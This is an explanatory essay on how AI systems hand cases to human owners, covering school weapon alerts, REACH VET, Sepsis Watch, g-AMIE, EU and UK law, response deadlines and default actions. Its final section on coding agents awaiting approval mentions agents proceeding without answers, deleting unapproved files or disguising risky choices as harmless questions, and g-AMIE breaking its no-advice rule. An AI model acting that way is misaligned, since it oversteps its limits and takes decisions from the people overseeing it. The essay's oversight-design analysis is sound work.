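Even that would not have been enough at Kenwood. According to the complaint, the principal took a screenshot of the alert and sent it to the resource officer, who forwarded it to the police. A screenshot does not update when an alert is cancelled, so the cancellation also has to reach people who got the alert second-hand. Because the sender may not know who those people are, whoever is about to act has to make the final check. The precinct could have phoned the district's safety office, or one of the ten police recipients,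 to ask whether the alert was still active.

Officers responding to a possible gunman in a school need not wait for a phone call to be answered, because a dispatcher can make the call while they are on their way. Six minutes passed between the principal's report and the first officer's arrival, which was long enough to do this. The Maryland Center for School Safety, a state agency, is studying how schools can detect weapons and rapidly report them to the police, with recommendations due in December 2026 (Maryland Center for School Safety, 2025). A method for reporting weapons quickly should also include a way to withdraw a report just as quickly.

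### Whether more recipients make a response more likely

The argument for notifying many people is that it lowers the chance that nobody responds. If each recipient has an 80% chance of responding, the chance that nobody does is 20% with one recipient and less than 1% with three. This assumes that each person is as likely to respond as they would be if they were the only one notified.

*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) describes an experiment in which students talked over an intercom from separate rooms until one of them seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear, 85% sought help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who believed one other person was listening and 31% of those who believed four others were. The researchers called this diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each person feels less obliged to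 act when others could.

These figures don't show that a larger group is less likely to help. If five people each have an independent 31% chance of responding, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%. That is almost exactly the figure for one person alone, so on this rough calculation the four extra listeners made a response no more likely.

People also seem less likely to act on a message when it goes to several recipients. In *Private e-mail requests and the diffusion of responsibility*, Barron and Yechiam (2002) got more replies, and more helpful ones, when they emailed a request to one person than when they addressed it to five. In Singh and colleagues' study of scan alerts, the odds of missing timely follow-up were about twice as high when the alert went to two clinicians instead of one. Perhaps each thought the other would deal with it, although patients with two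 clinicians may have had more complicated care.

Evidence from real emergencies is more encouraging. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020), in *Would I be helped?*, studied security-camera footage of 219 public disputes in three countries. At least one bystander stepped in about nine times out of ten, and someone was more likely to step in when more people were present. But fifteen people looking at their own phones, unlike bystanders in a street, can't see whether anyone is helping unless the system shows them who has accepted the case.

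Alerting more than one person protects against one person's absence. The only person on an alert list may be asleep, ill or without phone signal, and no deployer should rely on one person to respond to a possible shooting. If the case moves to a named backup when the first person doesn't accept it in time, the deployer gets the same protection and everyone knows whose turn it is to act.

Three people reviewed the Kenwood alert within two minutes, so there were enough responders. The problem was an unwanted response, which a long list of recipients also makes more likely. If each of fifteen recipients had a 1% chance of missing a cancellation and calling the police, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 14%.

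### What a handover message must contain

A receiver can act on a message only if it contains the information they would otherwise have to phone for. A usable alert to the Kenwood principal might have contained the following.

| What the receiver needs | Example |
|---|---|
| The finding, with its place, time and evidence | Possible handgun, front entrance, 7:04 p.m., with the picture |
| How reliable such findings are | Fewer than 1 in 100 of these alerts need the police |
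| Current status | Cancelled at 7:06 by school safety staff, no weapon seen |
| The action required and its deadline | None. Do not contact the police about this alert |
| The current owner and how to reach them | Before cancellation, the duty safety manager and a direct number. Afterwards, the same number for questions |
| A way to accept or refuse | Not needed for awareness. Reviewers get "I have this" and "I can't take this" |

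The status and required action should come first, where someone can't miss them by zooming in on a picture.

An alert's reliability needs particular care. The complaint says the software gave a 90% probability that the object in the Kenwood alert was a firearm. A principal who saw that figure would reasonably think there was almost certainly a gun. Yet the inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required police notification. Some of the others involved replica weapons or objects worth a closer look, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Still, the district's record is a better guide than the software's score to whether a principal needs to call the police.

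Some evidence from hospitals suggests that a standard format helps. Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, studied I-PASS, a format doctors used to hand over patients at a change of shift. It covers how ill the patient is, a summary, a list of things to do, and plans for what might go wrong. The receiver then restates the main points. Across nine hospitals, medical errors fell by 23% after the programme began. Doctors also received training and feedback, and the study compared periods before and after the change, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the format.

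Some handovers, such as asking a remote driving assistant whether a lane is clear, need much less background. The assistant still needs a current view of the road, because an answer based on an old one could send the car into a lane that has since been blocked.

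## Who owns the case and what an owner must be able to do

Whoever accepts a case becomes its owner. To finish it, the owner needs the authority to change the outcome, the competence to judge the case, enough information about it, and time to act, none of which comes from accepting the case.

Suppose a bank's AI system is unsure about a mortgage application from a self-employed plumber and passes it to a loan officer. She is the owner in name only if any one of these is true:

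- She can write a recommendation, but the bank's software rejects every applicant below a certain score whatever she writes.
- She has never learned to read a self-employed person's accounts.
- She can see the AI's score but not the plumber's bank statements.
- She has three minutes for a file that needs forty.

In all four versions, the bank can tell the plumber that a human decided, but the reviewer will probably go along with the score because she lacks the power or a good reason to depart from it. The first problem is visible in the bank's rules, but the others may appear only when someone watches her work. One bank's compliance officer was responsible for handling its alerts but lacked the resources to do so. That case belongs under "When more cases are deferred than people can review".

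Two people can divide a case between them, so one person need not meet all four conditions for the whole case. This works as long as each can do their own part and both know where one part ends and the other begins. Two American health programmes divide their cases this way.

### REACH VET: a coordinator and a clinician

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) provides health care to former members of the armed forces. Since 2017, its REACH VET programme has used a predictive model to search patients' health records every month. At each medical facility, the model lists the 0.1% of patients at the highest statistical risk of suicide. Each name on the list is a referral. *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a report by the government's auditors at GAO, describes how VA guidance assigns the work that follows.

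| Role | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Facility director | Appoint a REACH VET coordinator | None given |
| Coordinator | Open the list, find a suitable clinician for each veteran, notify the clinician and record this | Within a week of new names appearing |
| Clinician | Acknowledge the notice, look for gaps in the veteran's care, contact the veteran, discuss options and record this | The following week |
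| VA officials | Check on a dashboard whether staff have completed the steps | None given |

If the veteran already has a mental health clinician, that clinician takes the case. Otherwise it goes to the primary-care clinician or to mental health staff. The clinician is a sensible owner because they can change the treatment and often know the patient. The coordinator finds the clinician and makes sure the notice arrives.

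The clinician also has to make a difficult phone call. Matthew Miller, who directs suicide prevention at VA, told Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) that these conversations have no script. The caller tells veterans they are at elevated risk, offers help and asks what they think. Most veterans called will not be about to die. Of 30,288 flagged between March 2017 and June 2018, 84 (fewer than 3 in 1,000) died by suicide within six months. A clinician who treats the call as a test of the prediction may soon decide the list is useless. The task makes more sense as a review of care, which can turn up a missed appointment or an untreated illness even if the veteran isn't suicidal.

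Staff completed these tasks much more often after the launch. The table uses figures from *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a set of slides by McCarthy, a VA researcher. The last row is the share of veterans whom staff tried to contact multiplied by the share of those attempts that succeeded.

| Share of flagged veterans | March 2017 | December 2018 | September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator acknowledged the case | 87% | 98% | 100% |
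| Clinician acknowledged the case | 51% | 91% | 99% |
| Clinician re-evaluated the care | 46% | 88% | 99% |
| Staff tried to contact the veteran | 43% | 86% | 99% |
| Staff reached the veteran | 32% | 61% | 88% |

In the first month, more than a third of all cases stalled between the coordinator and the clinician. VA could see this because it recorded each person's acknowledgement separately; a count of cases sent would not have shown it.

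The figures are less informative about veterans whom the model flags again. According to GAO, 72% of the 351,234 identifications between February 2017 and June 2021 were repeats, and the model flagged more than 1,400 veterans over 20 times each. For a repeat, the clinician decides whether to contact the veteran and needs to write something down only if the care should change. This avoids pointless calls, but without a note, nobody can later tell whether the clinician considered the case or ignored the notice.

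### Whether REACH VET helped

McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, studied 173,313 VA patients. They couldn't just compare veterans before and after the model flagged them. People tend to enter the top risk group at a bad time in their lives, so many would have improved anyway. The researchers therefore used a "triple differences" design:

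1. They measured how flagged veterans changed between the six months before the flag and the six months after.
2. They subtracted the change among veterans just below the cut-off, who were not in the programme.
3. They ran the model on records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, made the same comparison there, and subtracted that result too.

The share of veterans with a documented suicide attempt fell by 10 percentage points among those flagged and 4 points among those just below the cut-off, a gap of 6. In the earlier period the falls were 7 and 3 points, a gap of 4. The programme was therefore associated with an extra fall of about 2 points, or 5 points after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Flagged veterans also completed slightly more outpatient appointments, had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits, and were more likely to get a new safety plan, which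 sets out what to do in a crisis.

The researchers found no reduction in deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed a larger group for up to two years and also found none. Their estimate for suicide after twelve months was compatible with anything from a 6% lower risk to a 67% higher one. They calculate that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm. Most of the researchers in both studies worked for VA.

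McCarthy and colleagues also couldn't test the parts of the programme separately. The fall in recorded attempts might be due to the phone call, the safety plan or the review of care, and nobody knows how much of it depended on having a named clinician.

### What the audits add, and the 2025 revision

GAO found that 76% of the veterans the model identified had no earlier suicide warning flag on their record. Yet officials at all seven facilities it interviewed said they already knew most of the listed veterans, because these veterans were in their care. Both can be true, since a clinician can know a patient well without having thought of them as suicidal.

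Time is a weaker point. Suicide prevention coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to engage veterans who didn't respond, and that support from supervisors varied between facilities. VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) has found similar problems in neighbouring programmes. Its *Audit Manager Discusses OIG Report on VHA's Suicide Prevention Coordinators* describes a 2022 audit which concluded that coordinators handling referrals from VA's crisis line needed better training, guidance and oversight. In testimony to Congress, Kroviak (2025), an OIG official, pointed to ill-defined roles and responsibilities in VA mental health care. This evidence suggests that some of the work behind REACH VET's 99% completion rate may be hurried, though it doesn't show that tasks go undone. The yearly outside evaluations of VA's mental health programmes don't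 settle the question because they leave out the coordinators, as The Center Square's *VA Seeks $727M for Suicide Prevention Programs Reviews Don't Cover* reports.

VA began using a revised model, REACH VET 2.0, in June 2025. The Fuller Project, a newsroom that covers women's issues, had reported in 2024 that the old model gave weight to being a white man but left out military sexual trauma and violence by a partner, both of which raise the risk of suicide among women veterans. The new version includes both and drops race and ethnicity, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). The old model used 61 variables, while *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reports 650 predictors for the new one.

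A different list changes the work of the people who receive it. About one in three women veterans tell their VA clinician that they have experienced military sexual trauma, compared with one in fifty men. A clinician who calls such a veteran may want help from the facility's coordinator for military sexual trauma. But VA OIG (2021) found that these coordinators often couldn't do their job because they had too little protected time, competing duties and few support staff. If that is still true, the new model will lead to some veterans being referred to coordinators who own their cases but can't follow through. The published evaluations cover the old model, so they don't show whether this happens.

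### Sepsis Watch: the nurses in between

Sepsis is a deadly complication of infection that doctors can treat but often struggle to recognise early. Duke University Hospital built Sepsis Watch, an AI system that estimates which emergency patients are likely to develop it. Experience with an earlier alert system had suggested that front-line staff, already tired of alerts, might not be the right people to receive more. According to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, the clinical team chose the hospital's rapid response nurses instead. These nurses check the patients on the system's list and contact the emergency physician about any who seem to be in danger.

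The nurse had the training to sort the alerts, and the physician had the authority to order treatment, but the nurse could not make the physician listen. She was also phoning about someone else's patient because of an algorithm's alert. In *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, says that when doctors asked why the system had picked out a patient, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm." Some doctors reacted with indifference or suspicion.

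The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish followed the project from its development. Elish (2018) draws on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation at Duke. In a later report, *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins argue that the new system broke existing working relationships and that the nurses did most of the work of repairing them. According to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, the nurses mediated between ranks in the hospital hierarchy and used what they knew about the team's schedules. Interviews in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* also show that the nurses worked out their own ways to approach physicians. One described reading the patient's complaint, history, laboratory values, medications and the emergency staff's notes, so that she had more than a score to go on.

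Duke had planned who would pass on the alerts, but the nurses worked out for themselves much of the tact and preparation that made physicians take the alerts seriously. Elish and Watkins call such work hidden and undervalued. A hospital that copied the software and the phone call but gave its nurses no extra hours for this work might get much worse results and blame the model. The fieldwork didn't study patient outcomes, so it can't show how many patients the nurses' efforts saved.

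A hospital could take some of this burden off the nurses by teaching them what the model measures and where it tends to be wrong, and by naming a senior physician they can call when a colleague dismisses an alert. Otherwise the nurse is left responsible for an outcome that only the physician can change.

### g-AMIE: a physician who approves the advice

In another design, the AI does most of the preparation but is not allowed to advise the patient. g-AMIE, a research system from Google, interviews the patient by text, then writes a summary, a list of possible diagnoses, a treatment plan and a draft message to the patient. A primary-care physician later reviews these and decides what to tell the patient. The AI therefore defers every case because a rule requires it, not because it is unsure.

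*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) reports a trial with 60 scenarios in a simulated clinic, where actors usually play the patients. The researchers compared the AI system, g-AMIE, with primary-care physicians and with a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Both groups of clinicians had to take a history without giving individual advice, and passed their work to a reviewing physician.

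Raters preferred g-AMIE's diagnoses and plans, judged the final notes and messages better after the physician's review, and thought its cases ended in better decisions. The physicians spent less time on a review than physicians in an earlier study spent on a whole consultation. The shorter time is encouraging, but the comparison is between two separate studies, and a review doesn't include the conversation with the patient. The researchers also warn that their setup probably understates what clinicians can do, since clinicians are normally allowed to give advice while taking a history.

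The reviewing physician has the authority and competence to own the case, but may lack the necessary information. g-AMIE scored 64.2% for asking about all the relevant warning symptoms, compared with 51.7% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 40.0% for physicians. Even with g-AMIE, the reviewer could still be approving a plan for a patient whom nobody had asked about chest pain. A clinic that adopts this design should let the physician send questions back to the patient or arrange a call, and should allow time for both.

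g-AMIE also kept to the ban on individual advice in only 90% of consultations. In the other 10% the patient heard something that no physician had approved. To own those cases properly, the physician would have to read the conversation as well as the summary, which would use up some of the time saved.

### What European and British law require

The EU AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that banks use to judge whether a person is creditworthy. Article 14 applies to the developer, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, the person assigned to oversight must be able to:

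- understand what the system can and can't do
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system.

Article 26 requires the deployer to give the job to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Neither article puts a duty on the employee. The developer and the deployer must enable the employee to do the work. The section "Who answers for a deferral that goes wrong" covers what happens if they fail.

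These articles name two of the four conditions of ownership, authority and competence, and much of Article 14 concerns a third, information. They do not mention the fourth, time, although a deployer would struggle to argue that someone given three minutes to review a file that needs forty has the "necessary support". A larger gap is that the articles concern oversight of a system, not ownership of a case. An overseer who switches off a faulty system has done what Article 14 provides for, but the applicants whose cases it was handling still need an answer.

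These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act itself lists, including credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. In these cases the affected person starts the handover, and the organisation needs an owner ready to receive it.

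The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. It lets organisations automate significant decisions more freely, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

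In their 2018 guidelines on Article 22, EU data-protection authorities said that oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. By that standard, none of the four loan officers at the start of this section would be meaningfully involved. The fourth fails because three minutes is too short to consider all the relevant data.

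In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores for lenders. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. So a lender can't safely rely on a rule that staff make the final choice. It needs to know whether staff ever depart from the score, and on what grounds. A low rate of disagreement proves little by itself, since the score might usually be right. The lender could learn more by giving staff some files with scores it knows are wrong.

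### The case for regulating the whole arrangement

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that lawmakers often go wrong before anyone chooses the reviewer. They call the mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old engineering habit of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". It works like this:

1. Lawmakers worry that an algorithm will miss something, such as an unusual circumstance.
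2. People are good at noticing unusual circumstances.
3. Lawmakers therefore require a human to take part in the decision.
4. They assume that the result will combine the strengths of both.

The fourth step is the weak one because people behave differently when they work with an algorithm than when they work alone. The loan officer might spot the plumber's unusual income if she starts with his accounts, but miss it if she sees a low score first. Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to regulate the whole system, including the technology, the people and the organisation around them. They point to railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as fields where regulators have done something like this.

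They also want the law to specify the human's role. The roles they list include correcting errors, taking over in an emergency, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the affected person, being accountable, slowing a process down, and linking a system to its users. These roles can conflict. g-AMIE's physician is supposed to correct errors and be accountable, and a faster review may serve neither purpose. The Sepsis Watch nurses mainly linked the system to the physicians, so a hospital that judged them only by how many of the AI's mistakes they caught would miss most of their value.

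The rule "a human must decide" is short, easy to check and gives the affected person somebody to talk to, and it is better than nothing where the human really has the power to decide. But the experience at Duke supports Crootof and colleagues, because choosing well-qualified nurses was not enough to make the arrangement work. Their approach may ask a great deal of regulators, who would need to understand every bank and hospital ward. Regulators could start with fairly easy checks, such as how many cases each reviewer has, how long they spend on each one, and whether the software lets them reverse a decision.

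The EU AI Act partly answers this criticism. Crootof and colleagues used the 2021 draft as an example of what not to do. That draft mentioned the reviewer's competence, training and authority only in its preamble, but the final Act requires deployers to ensure that reviewers have all three. The Act still leaves deployers to work out which role the human should play.

### A named person or a rota

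A deployer can make either one named person or a team the owner of a case. In a team, each member can assume that somebody else is handling the case, as can happen when an alert goes to several people at once. Team ownership can also lead everyone outside the team to stop feeling responsible. An example that doesn't involve AI comes from VA, which expects all its clinical staff to help screen patients for suicide risk. VA OIG's *Inadequate Staff Training and Lack of Oversight Contribute to VHA's Suicide Risk* (2024) reviewed how well this worked. More than half of facility staff thought screening was the suicide prevention team's job alone, according to Power 107's *VA suicide screening doubles after watchdog found mass failures*.

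"The staff" is an even vaguer owner. *VA Lists Suicide Prevention, EHR Applications in AI Inventory* (Smith, 2026) reports that when inspectors raised concerns about generative AI in VA clinics, VA replied that clinical decisions remain the responsibility of its staff. That rules out the software as an owner, but a patient still wouldn't know whom to call.

A named individual avoids this confusion and gets to know the case. This helps in REACH VET because a veteran at risk may need help for months, and a call from their own clinician is probably more welcome than one from a stranger. When the model flags the same veteran again, the coordinator usually notifies the same clinician. But individuals go on holiday, fall ill and change jobs. If the clinician leaves and nobody reassigns the veteran, the record will still list that clinician as the owner.

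A single named nurse can't own all sepsis cases, because patients can't wait for her next shift. A rota works better, provided that one identifiable person is on duty at any moment and hands over unfinished cases when the shift ends. Ownership then stays with the role as the people filling it change. When a REACH VET clinician is away, a colleague with the same authority to change treatment can likewise take over their cases.

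Some decisions may justify requiring two people to check them. When a high-risk system identifies someone from biometric data such as their face, Article 14 of the AI Act generally forbids the deployer to act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This differs from sharing a case among a team, because neither person can do the other's check. Someone still has to own the case while it waits for the second person, and follow up with that person if they don't answer.

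## Time limits, and what happens when nobody answers

An owner with the necessary authority and skill can still answer too late. Setting a response window means deciding when it starts, how long it lasts and what default action follows if nobody answers. A promise such as "we reply within 24 hours" specifies only the length.

### Where the clock starts

Suppose a benefits agency allows 24 hours for cases its AI system refers to caseworkers. At 9 a.m. on Monday, the system finds that a claimant's reported earnings don't match her employer's figures. It holds her payment and refers the case. The agency's software sends referrals in batches, so this one reaches the caseworkers' queue at 4 p.m. A caseworker accepts it at 11 a.m. on Tuesday and releases the money at 2 p.m.

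| The window starts at | Deadline | The decision at 2 p.m. on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, 9 a.m. Monday | 9 a.m. Tuesday | 5 hours late |
| Delivery, 4 p.m. Monday | 4 p.m. Tuesday | On time, with 2 hours to spare |
| Acceptance, 11 a.m. Tuesday | 11 a.m. Wednesday | On time, with 21 hours to spare |

The claimant waited 29 hours in every version. No caseworker could have seen the case for 7 of those hours, it sat in the queue for 19, and the caseworker had it for 3. If the window starts at detection, the agency is late, but it would be unfair to blame the caseworker. If it starts at acceptance, nobody is late, and a case that nobody accepts can never become late.

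The agency could avoid both problems by running two clocks. One would start at detection and time the agency's obligation to the claimant, and the other would start when the caseworker accepts the case and time only the caseworker's work.

### Ten seconds in a car

When an automated car needs its driver to take over, the request can't wait in a queue. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate on motorway-type roads without the driver's help. The regulation has applied since January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it.

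When the system can't continue, it issues a transition demand, a signal for the driver to take over, and the window starts. If the driver was using an on-board screen for something other than driving, such as a film, the car must switch that off at once, as UNECE explains in the regulation's introduction. The system keeps driving in the meantime, and the warning must become more insistent within four seconds. The driver accepts the demand by taking control of the car.

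If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, in which it turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. Unless the car or the system has a severe fault, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the demand starts before beginning the manoeuvre, which gives the driver some time to react.

The original regulation limited these systems to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the maximum to 130 km/h and added rules on lane changes and minimum-risk manoeuvres, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). A car covers about 170 metres in ten seconds at the old limit and about 360 metres at the new one, so a faster car has to detect a problem much further ahead to give the driver the same ten seconds.

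When the system can predict an event, such as the end of the motorway, the regulation requires the demand to come early enough for the car to stop before that point even if the driver never responds. A benefits agency could plan in the same way. If the claimant's rent is due on Friday, the window should end early enough for the default action to get money to her by then.

### Thirty days at a bank

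US banks must report suspicious transactions to the government, and many use software to find them. The OCC, which regulates national banks, says in *Suspicious Activity Reports (SAR)* that a bank has 30 calendar days to report after "initial detection" of facts that may justify a report. If the bank has no suspect on the date of detection, it can take another 30 days to identify one, but it must report within 60 days of detection even if it hasn't.

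Official guidance distinguishes the software's alert from the initial detection. According to guidance that BankersOnline reproduces, an automated system may flag a transaction, but the 30 or 60 days begin only after an appropriate review has led to the conclusion that the transaction is suspicious. Compliance Cohort's *SAR Filing Deadline* traces this position to October 2000, when it appeared in the first issue of a review published by FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports.

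An alert does not by itself start the clock for filing a report, because it only shows that something is unusual. A plumber who deposits $9,000 in cash may have sold his van. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the FFIEC manual that federal examiners use, places alerts in the first of five components of a monitoring system, well before the decision to file. If every alert started the clock, banks would have a reason to report customers before understanding what the customers had done.

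The difference can be large. Say the software flags an account on 1 March, an analyst opens the case on 20 March, and she concludes on 10 April that the activity is suspicious. Her bank has until 10 May to file, or until 9 June if it has no suspect. If the time limit had run from the alert, the first deadline would have been 31 March, eleven days after she opened the case.

This gives an analyst time to think, but a bank might postpone the deadline by leaving alerts unread. The guidance partly guards against that. A bank must begin its review promptly, and BankersOnline's *Date of “Initial Detection” and the 30-Day SAR Clock* includes a reminder to finish within a reasonable period, but neither requirement sets a number of days. Under the manual's test, the filing period starts when the organisation "knows or has reason to suspect" that the activity is suspicious, so it may already have been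 running for months at a bank that ignores obvious facts.

A banker raised a harder version of this problem with the ABA Banking Journal (2017). Suspicious activity had begun 18 months earlier, but the banker had only just learned of it. The banker asked whether the time limit started when anyone at the bank knew or only when the compliance department did. The answer cited the manual, which refers to "the organization". On that wording, if a branch manager had understood what was happening in the first month but told no one, the bank could already have missed the deadline.

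Under the rule, no report goes out automatically if nobody files in time. The bank has broken the law and still has to file. A month may be far too long to wait when a crime is ongoing, so the FDIC's version of the rule requires banks to telephone law enforcement immediately about violations that need urgent attention.

### Three hours on a hospital ward

A delay of hours matters in sepsis, but clinicians also need time to examine the patient. TREWS, a warning system developed at Johns Hopkins, searches patients' records for signs of sepsis and prompts a clinician to evaluate each alert. Adams and colleagues (2022, *Nature Medicine*) studied it at five hospitals, where it monitored 590,736 patients. They focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before any antibiotics were given.

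After adjustment for severity of illness, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) among patients whose clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than among the rest. If prompt confirmation caused the whole difference, it would prevent about 33 deaths per thousand such patients.

The faster response may not have caused the drop in deaths. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a review, describes the result as a reduction in deaths when clinicians acted on alerts within three hours, but nobody assigned patients at random to a fast or slow response. A patient with a high fever and falling blood pressure is easy to diagnose and treat, while someone with vague symptoms will probably have the alert confirmed later and might have done worse anyway. A well-staffed ward may open alerts sooner and also do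 everything else sooner. Adams and colleagues could adjust only for differences that appeared in the records. On the other hand, clinicians may respond fastest to the sickest patients, which would hide some of the benefit of responding quickly.

The study also compared patients on either side of a three-hour cutoff, but it did not test a three-hour deadline. Hospitals could test a deadline by sending reminders about unanswered alerts to randomly chosen wards and not to others.

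*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports how quickly clinicians responded to the 31,591 alerts the system produced over two years. They entered an evaluation within one hour for 53% of the alerts, within three hours for 73%, and eventually for 89%. About 3,500 alerts never received an evaluation, although clinicians may have treated some of those patients without entering one.

Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. After feedback from clinicians, the hospital where the researchers interviewed staff made the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting anyone, which probably raised that share. Waiting makes alerts more believable, but it also means that timing starts later, when the patient may already be sicker. A log that begins with the alert won't include that delay.

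Later research on other systems gives some support for sepsis alerts, though not for any particular deadline. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed eleven studies, of which only three reported what happened to patients in practice. In one of the three, a randomised trial at a single centre in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients in the group with alerts got antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% in the group with usual care. Random assignment makes this better evidence that alerts speed up treatment, but the trial didn't compare quick responses to alerts with slow ones.

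The widely used Epic Sepsis Model had a much worse reception. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. In an independent test, only 12% of its alerts were correct. If a hospital required clinicians to answer every alert within three hours, they would spend most of that effort dismissing false alarms and might learn to dismiss real ones just as quickly.

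### Four kinds of default action

When a window ends without an answer, the deployer has four options, which suit some cases much better than others.

| Default action | Car in traffic | Held benefit payment | Software agent awaiting approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the case | Not possible, because the car is still moving | Protects public money, but the claimant may miss her rent | Usually harmless, although the work stops |
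| Let the AI's proposal take effect | The car drives on in conditions it can't handle | She loses the money without a human decision | The agent deletes files that nobody agreed to delete |
| Take a safe fallback | The car slows and stops | She gets the undisputed part while the agency checks the rest | The agent skips the deletion and does other work |
| Pass the case on | Somebody else would have to take over within seconds | Another caseworker gets the case | Another person, or a second AI system, reviews the request |

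What happens when nobody answers is clearest for the car, but even its fallback is dangerous. "Minimum risk" means only that the alternatives are worse, and a car stopped on a motorway may still cause a crash.

For someone with no savings, holding the benefit payment for six weeks has much the same effect as refusing it, even though nobody has refused anything. She also may not have a decision to appeal against. The US Supreme Court recognised a similar problem in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), when it ruled that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their benefits, partly because people with nothing else to live on can't wait for one afterwards. The case concerned termination, so it doesn't settle how long an agency may hold a payment while it checks a mismatch.

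Paying the undisputed part is a better default, but it has risks. If the agency later finds it overpaid, the claimant may owe money she can't repay. If the system held the payment because a thief seemed to have taken over her account, paying could send her money to the thief. So an agency needs to choose a default for each reason for holding a payment, and tell the claimant which default applies.

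### When a software agent asks for approval

Software agents carry out tasks on a computer, such as editing code, and can ask a person before doing something risky. Their developers' documentation includes examples of every default in the table.

Anthropic lets agents built on its Claude models wait indefinitely for permission. If an answer could take days, the developer can shut the program down and resume the task later. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* similarly describes pausing an agent's run until a person or a policy approves or rejects the action. Waiting makes sense for an action like deleting files, because the files stay intact if nobody answers. But a request has no deadline unless the deployer sets one. Somebody also has to know that the agent is waiting, so Anthropic's guide explains how to send a notification by Slack, email or phone.

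Agents also ask questions to clarify a task, and have sometimes proceeded without an answer. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to continue when the user left a question unanswered. According to an Anthropic release note, it no longer does so by default. The current settings let users have it continue after 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes, using whatever options they had already selected.

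People disagree about what an agent should do when nobody answers because they use agents differently. Somebody who starts a long job before lunch doesn't want to come back and find that it stopped at the first question. Others rely on the questions as a safety check. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions* (Mercer, 2026), a blog post from a company that sells tools for agents, describes an optional timer after which OpenAI's Codex can choose its own answer. At the end of July 2026, users were still asking for a simple setting to turn the timer off. A user of the code editor Cursor made much the same request in *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*.

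Deployers should decide which requests can time out based on the consequences of proceeding without an answer, because an agent may phrase a dangerous choice as a harmless question. A timer is reasonable for choosing the colours of a chart but a bad idea for "Should I replace the old customer database?", which is a request for permission even though it looks like any other question on the screen.

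OpenAI recommends that agents doing authorised cybersecurity work "fail closed", meaning that an action doesn't run if its review times out or becomes unavailable. OpenClaw, an agent program, allows ten minutes for some approvals and returns a failure if the request times out.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex can also send requests to a second AI agent instead of waiting for a person. If the reviewing agent refuses, the first agent must find a safer method or stop and ask the user. Codex reports a timeout separately and tells the first agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. This distinction is useful because a timeout means the reviewer hasn't judged the action, so a timeout doesn't justify going ahead either. The second agent also can't take responsibility for the request, so a person still has to be available when the two agents get stuck.

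### Whether a strict deadline protects the affected person

The benefits claimant can't see the queue or hurry it along. A strict deadline gives her a date after which she can complain, and it gives a manager a reason to look for her case. It protects her even more if the default is in her favour, so that the agency must pay her when nobody answers in time. Otherwise the agency keeps her money while she waits and loses little by being slow.

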